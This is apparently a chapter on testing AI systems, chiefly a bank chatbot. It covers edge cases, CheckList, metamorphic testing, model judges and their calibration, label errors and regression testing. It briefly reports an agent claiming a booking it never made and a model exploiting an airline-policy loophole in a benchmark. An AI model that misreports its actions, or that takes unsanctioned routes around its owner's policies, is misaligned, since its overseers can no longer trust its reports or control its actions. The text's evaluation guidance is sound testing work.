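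Like the bank with its off-topic questions, people who test automatic brakes need cases in which the right response is to do nothing. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, a 2024 rule from the US road-safety regulator, describes the agency's earlier proposal, which included two tests for false alarms. The proposal also required cars to brake for an imminent collision at any speed above 10 km/h, but its tests went only up to 80 km/h, or 100 km/h if the driver was braking too, so no test checked the requirement at higher speeds.

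Language models can help find boundaries. In *A Systematic Approach for Assessing Large Language Model's Test Case Generation Capability*, Chang and Shirazi (2025) had GPT-4o and an older model write tests for small programs. The models found the boundary values in simple conditions but had trouble when the program did arithmetic. If the bank's limit were $10,000 a day minus whatever the customer had already sent, someone should check the model's test amounts by hand.

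### Combining conditions

Changing one condition at a time can miss a failure that occurs only when two conditions combine. AAA also dressed its dummy in the reflective clothing that road workers wear. In daylight the clothing did no harm and sometimes helped, so an engineer who tested it only then would have judged it safe. At night its effect depended on the car, ranging from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

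Testing every combination soon becomes expensive. Four dimensions with three values each give $3^4 = 81$ combinations. If the aim is only to try every pair of values together at least once, nine tests are enough:

| Test | Length | Language | Subject | Place in the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under five words | English | Finance | First message |
| 2 | Under five words | French | Finance and another subject | Tenth message |
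| 3 | Under five words | Both | Another subject | Just after a refusal |
| 4 | One paragraph | English | Finance and another subject | Just after a refusal |
| 5 | One paragraph | French | Another subject | First message |
| 6 | One paragraph | Both | Finance | Tenth message |
| 7 | Three pages | English | Another subject | Tenth message |
| 8 | Three pages | French | Finance | Just after a refusal |
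| 9 | Three pages | Both | Finance and another subject | First message |

The four dimensions can be paired in six ways, and each pairing has nine pairs of values, for a total of 54. Each test contains six of these pairs of values, so nine tests cover all 54 exactly once. Fewer than nine tests would not be enough, because length and language alone have nine pairs of values.

Running only nine tests leaves out 72 of the 108 possible combinations of three values, including a three-page French message about another subject. If the bank has reason to worry about a particular combination, it should add that case by hand.

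The test set should also include rare conditions from past incidents, since the team may not have thought to list them as dimensions. The bank might find a customer who asked about a dead parent's account, or one who pasted in a fraudster's email and asked whether to follow its instructions.

### CheckList

The same approach is harder to apply to language, where many important properties have no scale. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proposed CheckList, a method that organises tests in a matrix. The rows are capabilities a language system may need, such as handling vocabulary, typing errors, names, negation, the order of events, and who did what to whom. The columns are three types of test. For each cell, a tester asks what could go wrong, writes one or more tests and records how often the system fails them.

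Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. These are three of their tests, with results for Google's commercial service in late 2019:

- **Minimum functionality.** The tester writes simple cases with known answers. A template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" produces "I didn't love the food", which should be negative. Four negations, five verbs and ten things would give 200 sentences with the same label. Google's service failed 76.4% of the cases for negation.
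- **Invariance.** The tester makes a change that should not affect the output. Replacing "San Jose" with "Denver" in a tweet to an airline should leave the sentiment as it was. The service failed 20.8% of the time.
- **Directional expectation.** The tester makes a change that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its score more positive. The service failed 34.6% of the time, counting only rises of more than 0.1.

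The tests exposed faults that did not show up in held-out accuracy. Two research models were right on 91.5% and 93.9% of the held-out sentences that contained a negation, yet failed simple negation tests. All three commercial services, from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, failed at least 90% of cases like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." The commercial services correctly treated sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues caution that passing such a simple test does not establish that a system is fair.

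The researchers also ran two user studies. In the first, the Microsoft team responsible for one of the services spent about five hours with the method. The team already had its own tests for negation and other problems, and added new cases whenever it fixed a bug. It still came up with about 30 new tests, implemented the 20 or so it had time for, and found many bugs it had not known about. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers helped write the code.

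In the second study, eighteen people with experience in language processing spent two hours testing a model that predicts whether two questions mean the same thing. Six worked unaided as a comparison group, six received the list of capabilities, and six received the list and a tool for filling in templates.

| Average per person | Unaided | List of capabilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
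| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases in each test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth investigating | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the increase in bugs found came from the list, which takes almost no effort to provide. The templates multiplied the number of cases by about 40 but added less than one bug per person. Participants rated the severity of the bugs they found, though a newcomer who rated them again reached nearly the same totals. Each group had only six people, so the exact figures are weak evidence.

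### Metamorphic testing

The second and third columns of CheckList come from an older technique in software engineering, metamorphic testing, which helps when nobody knows the correct output. The tester states a relation that should hold between the outputs for two or more related inputs. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as

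$$\mathcal{R}_i(x_1,\dots,x_n) \Rightarrow \mathcal{R}_o(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n)).$$

Here $f$ is the system, $\mathcal{R}_i$ is a relation between the inputs and $\mathcal{R}_o$ is the relation expected between the outputs. If the inputs satisfy $\mathcal{R}_i$ but the outputs do not satisfy $\mathcal{R}_o$, the test has found a possible fault. In one example, GPT-4 was asked whether one statement followed from another. It answered that this was undetermined, but after a rewording that should have made no difference, it answered that the statement did follow. At least one answer had to be wrong, and the tester could tell this without knowing which.

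The bank can use this for case 6, the credit-score question, because rule 7 already states such a relation. If the tester changes "while preparing for job applications" to "before I look for a flat", the substance of the credit advice should not change.

The technique also works outside language. *Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022) adapted CheckList to an agent that plans its moves in a strategy game with two identical lanes. Swapping the lanes should not change the agent's estimate of its chance of winning. Other rules applied to a single prediction, for example that a damaged base never regains health. AI researchers who tried the system found previously unknown flaws in the agent's planning.

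Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from 44 earlier papers, implemented 36 of them and ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4 and two other models, all now old. The models violated the expected relation in 18% of the tests on average, with rates for individual relations ranging from 0% to 80%. The original inputs came from labelled datasets, so they could compare the relation checks with checks against the labels. In about 11% of the tests, the model answered the original input correctly but broke the relation, a fault that labels alone would have missed. In about 26%, the original answer was wrong but the relation held. A model that makes the same mistake twice passes an invariance test, so the bank still needs cases with known answers.

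Some violations are false alarms. Cho and colleagues checked 937 violations by hand and found that about 60% were real faults. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes their testing tool, reports false-alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. The usual cause is a change to the input that was supposed to leave the correct output the same but did not. Replacing one place name with another should not affect the sentiment of a tweet, but replacing "Canada" with "Japan" in the bank's case 1 may change the correct transfer fee.

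### Cases written by language models

Writing tests for a matrix takes time. In *AutoTestForge*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that a person needs about an hour to write five to seven templates, and up to two working days for a full set. They had language models write the templates instead, filled them in automatically and checked the labels with a vote among five smaller models. They dropped a case as too easy if all five models agreed with its label, and had another language model rewrite it if two or fewer agreed. Further steps replaced words, added details about people's backgrounds and introduced typing errors.

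The models under test failed 30.89% of the resulting sentiment cases, compared with 15.97% of CheckList's. For judging whether two texts had the same meaning, the figures were 34.58% and 17.83%. Part of this rise follows from the method, though Xing and colleagues present it as better error detection. Dropping the cases that every voter gets right leaves a harder set, and half of the eight models under test were also voters. Cases with wrong labels also count as detected errors. Replacing a word could turn "delicious food" into "acceptable food", and a model that then stopped calling the sentence positive might be right.

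The processing also made the text worse. An automatic classifier rated 0.71% of the cases from one set of model-written templates as low quality before processing and 31.91% afterwards. The classifier judged the writing, not the labels, so these figures do not show how many cases were invalid.

Ordinary programming provides more direct evidence on invalid tests, since a computer can often detect a broken test there. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) reports that only about 40–50% of the unit tests that language models generated were usable. Usable tests can also miss most faults. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), suites written by language models detected at most about 30% of the faults in a set of Python functions, even when the models received inputs that triggered the faults and a description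 of the intended behaviour. These rates may not apply to a chatbot's test cases, and they will change with newer models.

Teams can filter generated cases before using them. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) describes a form of invariance testing in which a model writes close variants of an existing instruction. An automatic checker then removes any variant that might be flawed. This loses some good variants, which is reasonable when new ones are easy to generate. The researchers refined the checker on 900 cases in which they had told the model to plant errors.

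The bank could use a model to generate cases for every cell of its matrix, but a person should read each case the assistant fails before anyone tries to fix the assistant. That person should also read a sample of the cases it passes, because a wrong expected answer can also make a bad output look correct.

### A suite of driving scenarios

Automated driving has some of the largest collections of extreme cases. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), by Kusano, Beatty and colleagues at Waymo, describes the collection the company used before it began carrying passengers without a driver in San Francisco and central Phoenix. In each scenario, another road user does something surprising and the car has to react urgently.

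The engineers first combined types of road user, positions, manoeuvres and road features, and discarded combinations that could not lead to a collision. They compared the rest with crash databases and with recordings of crashes and near misses. Many scenarios came from the company's earlier service in the suburbs of Phoenix, so the engineers looked at how the new areas differed. Their test vehicles encountered eight to nine times as many pedestrians there, and crowds of more than 20 people were 50 times as likely in San Francisco as in the suburbs. The engineers added scenarios in which a pedestrian breaks away from a crowd, a scooter rider suddenly leaves a crossing, or someone jumps from the back of a double-parked delivery truck.

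The suite grew to more than 13,000 scenarios, of which 48% involved a pedestrian or cyclist and 52% another vehicle. The engineers ran them in simulation, mostly with sensor data recorded on a test track. They also repeated about 70 of them on a real track to check that the simulation did not make the car look safer than it was.

The oracle was a model of a human driver who is sober and watching the road at the moment of danger. The engineers divided the scenarios into 35 safety groups, such as vehicles cutting across the car's path. These groups serve the same purpose as the bank's slices. In each group, and for vehicles and vulnerable road users overall, the system had to do at least as well as the model driver on both collisions and events likely to cause serious injury. It met these criteria, which still allowed it to do worse than the model driver in individual scenarios.

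A check against road tests, however, found gaps in the suite's coverage. Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 simulated collisions that might have happened if the test driver had not taken over. The suite had no matching scenario for 106 of them (25%). In 46 of those, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in a way that the engineers had not anticipated. They added the missing scenarios, but the result shows how much a systematic list can omit even after years of work. All of this evidence also comes from the company that makes the product.

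People disagree about whether such a suite should stay fixed. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) criticises the set scenarios of Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, because they allow comparisons between vehicles but do not test a particular vehicle hard enough to expose its own weaknesses. Kusano and colleagues respond to this general criticism that changing the scenarios to suit each version of the software makes it difficult to compare versions. They keep a fixed suite for comparison and use other simulations to look for unknown failures, which seems the better arrangement if a team has the resources for both.

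### Failures between the extremes

Even with a thorough set of extreme cases, a learned model can pass at both ends of a range and fail in the middle. If a program compares a distance with one fixed threshold, cases on either side of the threshold check the rule for the whole range. A learned model may not make such a comparison, and its output can change several times between two tested points.

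Imagine a car travelling at 60 km/h when a pedestrian steps into the road. The car brakes correctly if the pedestrian is 5 m or 100 m ahead but does not react at 40 m, perhaps because the training images included few people at that distance. With firm braking of 8 m/s², the car needs

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{16.7^2}{2 \times 8} \approx 17 \text{ m}$$

to stop. At 5 m it will hit the pedestrian whatever it does, and at 100 m it has several seconds to spare. At 40 m it can stop if it starts braking within about 1.4 seconds, so the two extremes have missed a distance at which a prompt reaction decides the outcome.

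Real track tests hint at such irregularity. Cellina, Donà and colleagues (2026), in *Will it stop?*, drove two production cars towards a stationary dummy car. In standard conditions, emergency braking succeeded every time below 40 km/h and had mixed results above that. A couple of runs between 60 and 80 km/h succeeded, yet a few failed at speeds covered by the UN regulation, which applies up to 60 km/h. Of 20 runs at up to 70 km/h, four failed. These runs showed no statistically significant link between speed and failure, but so small a sample could easily miss one.

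The failures were more clearly linked to how much the driver's speed varied during the approach, which a list of speeds would leave out. On average, it varied about six times as much in five failed runs as in seven successful ones. Cellina and colleagues suggest that the system may have treated the variation as a sign that the driver was in control. They pooled the results for both cars, so some of the pattern could reflect differences between the cars.

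The obvious remedy is a sweep, which tests the range at regular steps. Going from 5 m to 100 m in steps of 5 m takes 20 tests instead of two, and one of them is at 40 m. This sweep will find any failing stretch at least 5 m long, but has only a 40% chance of hitting a 2 m stretch that could be anywhere in the range. After a failure at 40 m, the tester can try every metre from 36 to 44, which takes eight more tests and shows roughly where the failure begins and ends.

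The cost rises quickly when other conditions vary too. *CarlaNCAP* (2025) describes a Euro NCAP scenario in which the car approaches a walking pedestrian at 20 to 60 km/h. Steps of 5 km/h give nine speeds, and the total grows as follows:

| What the sweep includes | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| 20 distances | 20 |
| 9 speeds | 180 |
| Day and night | 360 |
| Ordinary and reflective clothing | 720 |
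| Three runs of each test | 2,160 |

At ten minutes a run, the cases in the last row would take 360 hours to test on a track. Simulation is much faster but still has limits. Kusano and colleagues estimate that testing every possible appearance of other road users would make their suite hundreds to thousands of times larger, bringing it to millions of scenarios. They say that also covering every step in speed would make the programme intractable. They choose representative values instead and evaluate the car's perception separately.

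A targeted search can sometimes replace an even sweep of the inputs. *Property-Driven Black-Box Testing of Numeric Functions* (Sharma, Melnikov et al., 2023) describes a program that checks a property that should hold everywhere, such as monotonicity, which means that raising an input never lowers the output. The program trains a simpler model to imitate the system, uses a logical solver to find an input where the imitation breaks the property, and tries that input on the real system. If the real system satisfies the property, the program retrains the imitation and searches again. With four learned functions and 11 properties, it found violations in 30 of the 44 combinations, compared with 22 for an ordinary property-testing tool. The functions took numbers as input, and camera images would be much harder to search.

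The bank's assistant might quote the right fee for $1 and for $10,000 but the wrong one for $2,500. A sweep can catch such errors with little effort, because the correct fees are in the price list and a script can ask for the fee on 200 different amounts overnight and check every answer. Sweeping message lengths takes more work because someone has to judge the replies, so the bank might test only five lengths between a few words and three pages.

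### What a pass rate on extremes leaves out

A system's failure rate on extreme cases, like its failure rate on the inputs that Lee and Kahng's system generated, is not an estimate of how often it will fail in use. Kusano and colleagues state this limit for their own suite. They do not weight the scenarios by how often each occurs on the road or use the results to calculate a crash rate.

A rate for use would need those weights. If $w_k$ is the share of real inputs that belong to group $k$ and $f_k$ is the failure rate in that group, the overall rate is

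$$F = \sum_k w_k f_k.$$

Suppose the bank's assistant fails 2 of 100 ordinary cases and 40 of 100 extreme ones, so its pass rate on the suite is 79%. If extreme messages make up 1% of what customers send, the failure rate in use is about $0.99 \times 0.02 + 0.01 \times 0.40 = 2.4\%$, and if they make up 10%, it is 5.8%. Adding more cases of either kind could change the 79% even if the assistant stayed the same.

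The calculation also assumes that the cases in each group resemble the real messages in it, which is doubtful for extremes invented to cause trouble. It covers only the groups the bank has tested. If the assistant handles short and very long messages correctly but fails on half-page ones, the real failure rate could be higher than the rate in either tested group, even before allowing for the uncertainty from having only 100 cases in each.

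## Deciding whether an output passes

The failure rates in the last calculation are only as reliable as the verdicts they are based on. A person or program judged two ordinary answers and 40 extreme ones to be bad, and some of those verdicts may have been wrong.

### The oracle problem

In *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if it has no oracle (a way to check whether its output is correct), or if finding the correct output is possible in principle but too hard in practice. Scientists, for example, often write programs to calculate values nobody knows, so they have nothing to compare the output with. A partial remedy is to have someone else independently write a program for the same calculation, then compare the outputs. If they differ, at least one program is wrong, but if they match, both programmers may have made the same mistake.

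Researchers call the difficulty of deciding whether an output is correct the oracle problem, an oracle being any means of making that decision. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) sorted 694 publications by the kind of oracle they dealt with. In 317 the oracle was a formal specification, and in 245 testers derived it from something else, such as documentation or an earlier version of the program. Another 76 relied on general knowledge, such as the fact that a crash is nearly always a fault. Only 56 covered cases with no automatic oracle, where a person has to check the outputs, as is often true for chatbots.

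Barr and colleagues also define two properties that an oracle should have. Let $D(a)$ mean that the oracle accepts an output $a$, and $G(a)$ that $a$ really is acceptable. The oracle is sound if $D(a) \Rightarrow G(a)$, so it never accepts a bad output. It is complete if $G(a) \Rightarrow D(a)$, so it never rejects a good one. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls accepting a bad output a "miss" and rejecting a good one a "false alarm". Most graders make both mistakes, and making a grader stricter usually leads to fewer misses but more false alarms.

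### Choosing a grader

Anthropic advises teams to write graders in ordinary code where they can, use model judges where they need to, and use human graders sparingly. Code is fast and cheap to run, grades the same output the same way every time, and makes it easy to see why an output failed. The bank can start with the simplest grader that might suit a case and switch to a more expensive one if the verdicts are wrong.

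The simplest check is an exact match with a stored answer, which suits outputs from a fixed list. If the assistant also labels each message with the department that should handle it, a test can check whether the label is "payments". Exact match fails on free text. "The fee is $12" and "You'll pay $12" are equally good answers to case 1, the question about sending money to Canada, but they can't both match the stored answer.

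A script can instead extract the amount and compare it with the price list. Calculated numbers also need a tolerance, because correct calculations may round differently and too strict a match would fail some of them. The bank might accept a monthly loan payment within one cent of the stored figure. Too loose a tolerance passes real errors. A 1% margin would be harmless in a rough savings forecast, but it would allow the assistant to misstate the $10,000 transfer limit by $100. The script may also pass a reply that gives $12 as the fee for another country, because it checks only the amount.

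When many answers are acceptable, a script can check a property that all of them should have, as metamorphic tests do for pairs of outputs. In case 5, the assistant must not make any claim about a competitor's savings account, so a script could fail any reply that names the competitor. That check would wrongly fail "I can't compare our account with Northbank's" and wrongly pass "You won't find a better rate on this street."

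If the bank lets the assistant open payment disputes itself, what it does in case 2 matters more than how it words its reply. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that writes "Your flight has been booked", but the test is whether the database contains a reservation. The bank's script would check that a dispute exists for the right payment and amount, and that nothing else changed. Anthropic prefers this to checking that the agent took particular steps in a set order, because agents often find valid routes that the designers didn't expect. But a required step, such as confirming the customer's identity, needs its own check, because the dispute record would look the same if the assistant had skipped it.

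A script can't recognise the "sound general advice" on credit scores that case 6 requires, so the bank needs a model judge with a rubric. Anthropic recommends judging each criterion separately and letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it has too little information. It also recommends partial credit, because a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund has done better than one that fails immediately.

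A rubric with missing criteria can make a judge's findings useless. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. A model judge scored each conversation on customer intent, brand voice and personalisation. Human reviewers confirmed 30 recurring faults, and half of them, such as losing track of the cart, fitted none of these criteria. The judge often flagged such faults anyway. Across 220 conversations it wrote 114 notes about carts or order confirmations, but it scored 113 of those conversations under brand voice. None of them failed the final check, which covered only crashes and violations of a few fixed rules and did not use the judge's scores. The bank can guard against both problems by giving every requirement its own criterion, then submitting a few answers it knows are bad to check that they fail.

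Human experts come last because they are expensive, although the other graders are supposed to reproduce their verdicts. The bank should save the experts' time for checking the model judge and for answers where a mistake would be costly, such as advice to a customer in debt.

### Comparing a judge with people

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models detect bad outputs. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students, then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Experts labelled all the feedback from six of the models, which took about 200 hours for five of them. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

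The judges' overall accuracy hid this weakness. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that accepted everything would agree with the experts 92.5% of the time. A judge that accepted 96% of the valid feedback and rejected 25% of the invalid would agree

$$0.925 \times 0.96 + 0.075 \times 0.25 \approx 91\%$$

of the time, which is slightly worse than not reading the feedback at all.

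Combining the judges helped only a little. When Jain and colleagues rejected any feedback that at least four of the 14 judges labeled invalid, they caught only 30.9% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone caught 53.5% but also rejected 16% of the valid feedback.

Those models are now old, and the study covered one task. Other judges are too strict. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) describes a judge built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that assesses ways of combining conflicting edits to a program. It passed none of the 111 solutions that people had found unacceptable, but it also passed only 117 of the 181 (64.6%) that they had found acceptable. The bank can't assume that its own judge will be lenient or strict, so it has to measure both how often the judge passes bad outputs and how often it fails good ones.

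When checking a model judge against people, it also helps to know how often people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a model judge agreed with human annotators on 86.7% of verdicts about whether a response violated a rubric, nearly as often as pairs of annotators agreed with each other (88.9%).

He, Shan and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* that some comparisons of this kind favour the judge. Researchers often compare the judge with the median rating of a panel, but compare the panel's members with one another. The median is easier to match because it smooths out individual quirks. He and colleagues instead compared each panel member with the median of the others. They did this for ratings of code summaries, code readability and commit messages, which are short descriptions of changes to a program. In all three collections, the best judge from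 the original research did worse overall than the people. Using Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 as judges did not consistently improve the results.

In some of the original data, the judge appeared to outperform people on the items they disagreed about most. A study by He and colleagues shows that the way researchers choose the items can create this effect. If they choose items on which certain raters disagreed, those raters will look inconsistent compared with the judge, whose ratings played no part in the selection. For code summaries, a human rater who took the judge's place showed the same apparent advantage.

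### Calibrating the bank's judge

To calibrate its judge, the bank needs experts to label a sample of the assistant's answers as good or bad. The experts should not see the judge's verdicts while they label. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the judge's verdicts, which could have biased the labels towards them. The bank should also keep the answers it uses to improve the rubric separate from those it uses to measure the judge's errors, for the same reason developers hold out a test set.

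An assistant that works well gives few bad answers, so the bank may have to add some from older versions. Suppose it then has 80 good answers and 20 bad ones, and the judge passes 76 of the good ones (95%) and 4 of the bad ones (20%).

Let $s$ be the share of good answers that the judge passes, $f$ the share of bad answers that it passes, and $\theta$ the true share of good answers. The judge's overall pass rate is then

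$$p = \theta s + (1-\theta) f, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{p - f}{s - f}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges. If the bank's judge passes 90% of 1,000 new answers, the estimated true rate is

$$\theta = \frac{0.90 - 0.20}{0.95 - 0.20} \approx 93\%.$$

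Good answers far outnumber bad ones, so the judge wrongly fails more answers (47 of about 933 good ones) than it wrongly passes (13 of about 67 bad ones). The true pass rate is therefore higher than the judge's.

The bank based the 20% on only 20 bad answers, so it could easily be wrong. This table shows how the estimate would change, both for this assistant and for a worse one that passes only half the time:

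| Share of bad answers that the judge really passes | True rate if the judge passes 90% | True rate if the judge passes 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94.4% | 50.0% |
| 10% | 94.1% | 47.1% |
| 20% | 93.3% | 40.0% |
| 30% | 92.3% | 30.8% |
| 50% | 88.9% | 0% |
| 75% | 75.0% | Impossible |

If the 20% figure for bad answers the judge passes is off by ten points, the estimated true rate for the bank's assistant changes by only about one point, because few of its answers are bad. The same error changes the estimate for the worse assistant by seven to nine points. If the bank's judge were as lenient as most of those in Jain and colleagues' study and passed 75% of bad answers, the true rate for the bank's assistant would also be 75%, rather than 93%.

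When the observed pass rate is 90%, an error in the estimate that the judge passes 95% of good answers matters more. If the judge actually passes 98% of good answers, the true share of good answers is about 90%, and if it passes only 90% of them, the true share is 100%.

Lee and colleagues also give a formula for a confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true rate, that allows for errors in both figures. For the bank, the 95% interval runs from about 87% to 100%. If the experts had instead labelled 100 randomly chosen answers and passed 93, the interval would be about 86% to 97%, which is narrower even though it doesn't use the judge.

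This is a common result when a judge is only fairly accurate. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and none would have given a more precise estimate than using the same human labels to grade directly. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to improve on direct grading. For a one-off estimate, the bank might therefore do better to have its experts grade a random sample. The judge is more useful when the bank repeatedly wants verdicts on many cases.

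When the labelled sample contains very few bad answers, the correction can produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated how often recommended items existed in a catalogue. For films, the labelled sample contained only three recommendations that were not in the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

The bank must also recalibrate the judge if it replaces the model behind the assistant, because the judge may make different mistakes on the new model's answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models on exam questions. In biology, the gap between the judge's pass rates on good and bad answers, $s - f$, was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. The correction divides by this gap, so a small gap magnifies any mistake in the error rates. In one comparison, using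 the same error rates for both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

Jain and colleagues also assumed that a judge's error rates stay the same from one model to another, and had more success. After calibrating their judges on labelled feedback from five models, they estimated the share of valid feedback to within 1.2 percentage points. So a judge's error rates are sometimes stable across models, but the bank needs fresh labels to find out whether that is true of its own judge.

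### Errors in the expected answers

A correct output can fail because the test case is wrong. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published research. According to Anthropic, its model Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42%. A researcher at the company then found that the grader had rejected "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness, so their results could not be reproduced exactly. After Anthropic fixed these problems and used a less constrained scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools), the score rose to 95%.

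Anthropic does not break down the rise, so some of it may have come from the scaffold. The company also had a reason to look for unfair failures, because it was testing its own model. Rechecking only failures can raise a score but never lower it, so a team should recheck a sample of passes too.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found a different fault in its own tasks. The instructions for some tasks gave the agent a target score, but the grader required a higher one. As a result, models that followed the instructions got lower marks than models that ignored the target.

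The right verdict is less obvious in a task from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service problems. Opus 4.5 had to help a customer book a flight, and did so by finding a loophole in the airline's policy. The grader marked this as a failure. Anthropic considers it a better solution for the customer than the expected one, though the airline might disagree. If the bank's assistant found an unintended way to waive a fee, the assistant's owner would have to decide whether to allow it, then change the test case or the policy to match.

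Well-established test sets also contain wrong answers. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten widely used test sets. They used an algorithm to find labels that were probably wrong and had people check them. They estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average, and at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs.

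Even a few errors in the stored answers can make a worse system look better. If the stored fees in three of the bank's 100 cases are out of date, a perfect assistant scores 97%, while an assistant that still uses the old fees in those three cases can score 100%.

Label errors can come from poor instructions as well as carelessness. Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025), in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*, list vague guidelines and a lack of expertise among the causes. For example, someone who labels street photographs may not know whether a pedestrian's reflection counts as a pedestrian. Peng and colleagues propose that the people who need the labels and the people who produce them agree on the purpose in advance, then write a separate rule for each difficult situation. They matched this method against 18 known types of label error and tried it on one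 automotive case, but have not yet measured how many errors it prevents.

### When experts disagree

Better instructions won't remove every disagreement between raters. Six people rated the commit messages that He and colleagues analysed on how well each one described the change and how well it explained the reason for it. All six gave the same description score to only 8.5% of messages and the same explanation score to only 21%. Raters' standards can also change as they work, which is called criteria drift.

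As with case 6, the bank should first look for a gap in the case or its rules. But sometimes experts prefer different replies even though each would accept the other's. One may prefer a short reply about disputing a payment, while another prefers one that lists every step. The bank can then record both as reference answers or remove length from the criteria. Forcing the experts to choose one would make the grader fail good answers.

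Other disagreements persist because people weigh things differently. Suppose a customer with several debts asks how to apply for another loan. One expert wants the assistant to explain the application, and another wants it to suggest debt advice first. The head of support can choose a policy, but until then the bank should keep each expert's verdict and report the split. With three experts and 100 answers, the result might be:

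| Experts who pass the answer | Number of answers |
|---|---|
| All three | 82 |
| Two | 8 |
| One | 4 |
| None | 6 |

The pass rate is 90% by majority vote, 82% if all three experts must approve, and 94% if one is enough. A model judge calibrated on the majority verdicts can estimate only the 90% figure. Lee and colleagues' correction assumes that people agree or have a fixed way to settle their differences, so its confidence interval leaves out the uncertainty about which standard to use. The bank can also report the judge's agreement separately for the 88 answers on which the experts were unanimous and the 12 on which they split. If the judge disagrees with all three experts, it is probably wrong, but if it agrees with only one, the answer may be another case that needs a clearer rule.

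## Rerunning the suite after every change

Once the bank has test cases and graders it trusts, it can reuse them each time it changes the assistant. The aim is to find regressions, meaning behaviour that was acceptable before a change but not after it. Programmers have long rerun tests for this reason, but a change to a learned model is more likely than a change to ordinary code to have unintended effects.

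### What counts as a change

An engineer who edits a date function in an ordinary program can look up which other parts of the program use it and test those parts. Nobody can do this for a language model, because the same internal numbers produce both the answer about transfer fees and the refusal to discuss football. The bank should therefore rerun its whole suite after any of these changes:

| Change | How it can affect unrelated behaviour |
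|---|---|
| Retraining, or new training data | Training adjusts the model's internal numbers together |
| Prompt edit | The model processes the whole prompt with every message |
| Supplier's model update | Any behaviour may differ, and the supplier may not announce the update |
| New retriever (the component that finds documents for the model) | Some questions now bring up worse documents |
| New tool or setting | An agent may use the tool where it isn't needed, or spend less effort on hard tasks |
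| New hardware or serving software | Small rounding differences can change one word and then everything after it |

Even repeating the same training can change which cases fail. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers at the start of training. Each was right on 78.3% of the test images, but their results differed on 10.4% of the test images. Changing the retriever has a similar effect on individual questions, which *RAGFlip* (2026) examines separately from average search quality.

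Changes to hardware also alter some results. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran a Llama model twice on about 25,000 benchmark questions with the same command. They set its temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero. Even so, 1.3% of the verdicts changed, and 2.7% changed on a different type of chip. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can affect the total.

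Suppliers' updates are the hardest to manage because the developer does not control them. Ma, Yang and Kästner's *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (2023), an early study of the problem, tested how well five OpenAI models released between March 2022 and September 2023 labelled online comments as toxic or not. It used four prompts and two collections of comments, and treated each of the ten pairs of models as a possible update. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the combinations of prompt, collection and update, and in 70.2% of those it fell by more than five points. In one collection, the prompt that worked best on the four older models scored 8.7 points lower than another prompt on the newest.

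These figures are out of date, since OpenAI had already scheduled four of the five models for retirement in 2024. But suppliers still replace their models every few months, and newer studies find the same kind of regression.

### A procedure for each change

The bank can follow the same steps whether it has edited one sentence of the prompt or replaced the model:

1. Freeze a baseline by saving the current version's answers and verdicts on every case.
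2. Make one change.
3. Run the new version on the whole suite in a clean environment.
4. Compare the two versions case by case.
5. Read every new failure.
6. Block the change, accept it, or revise it and return to step 3.

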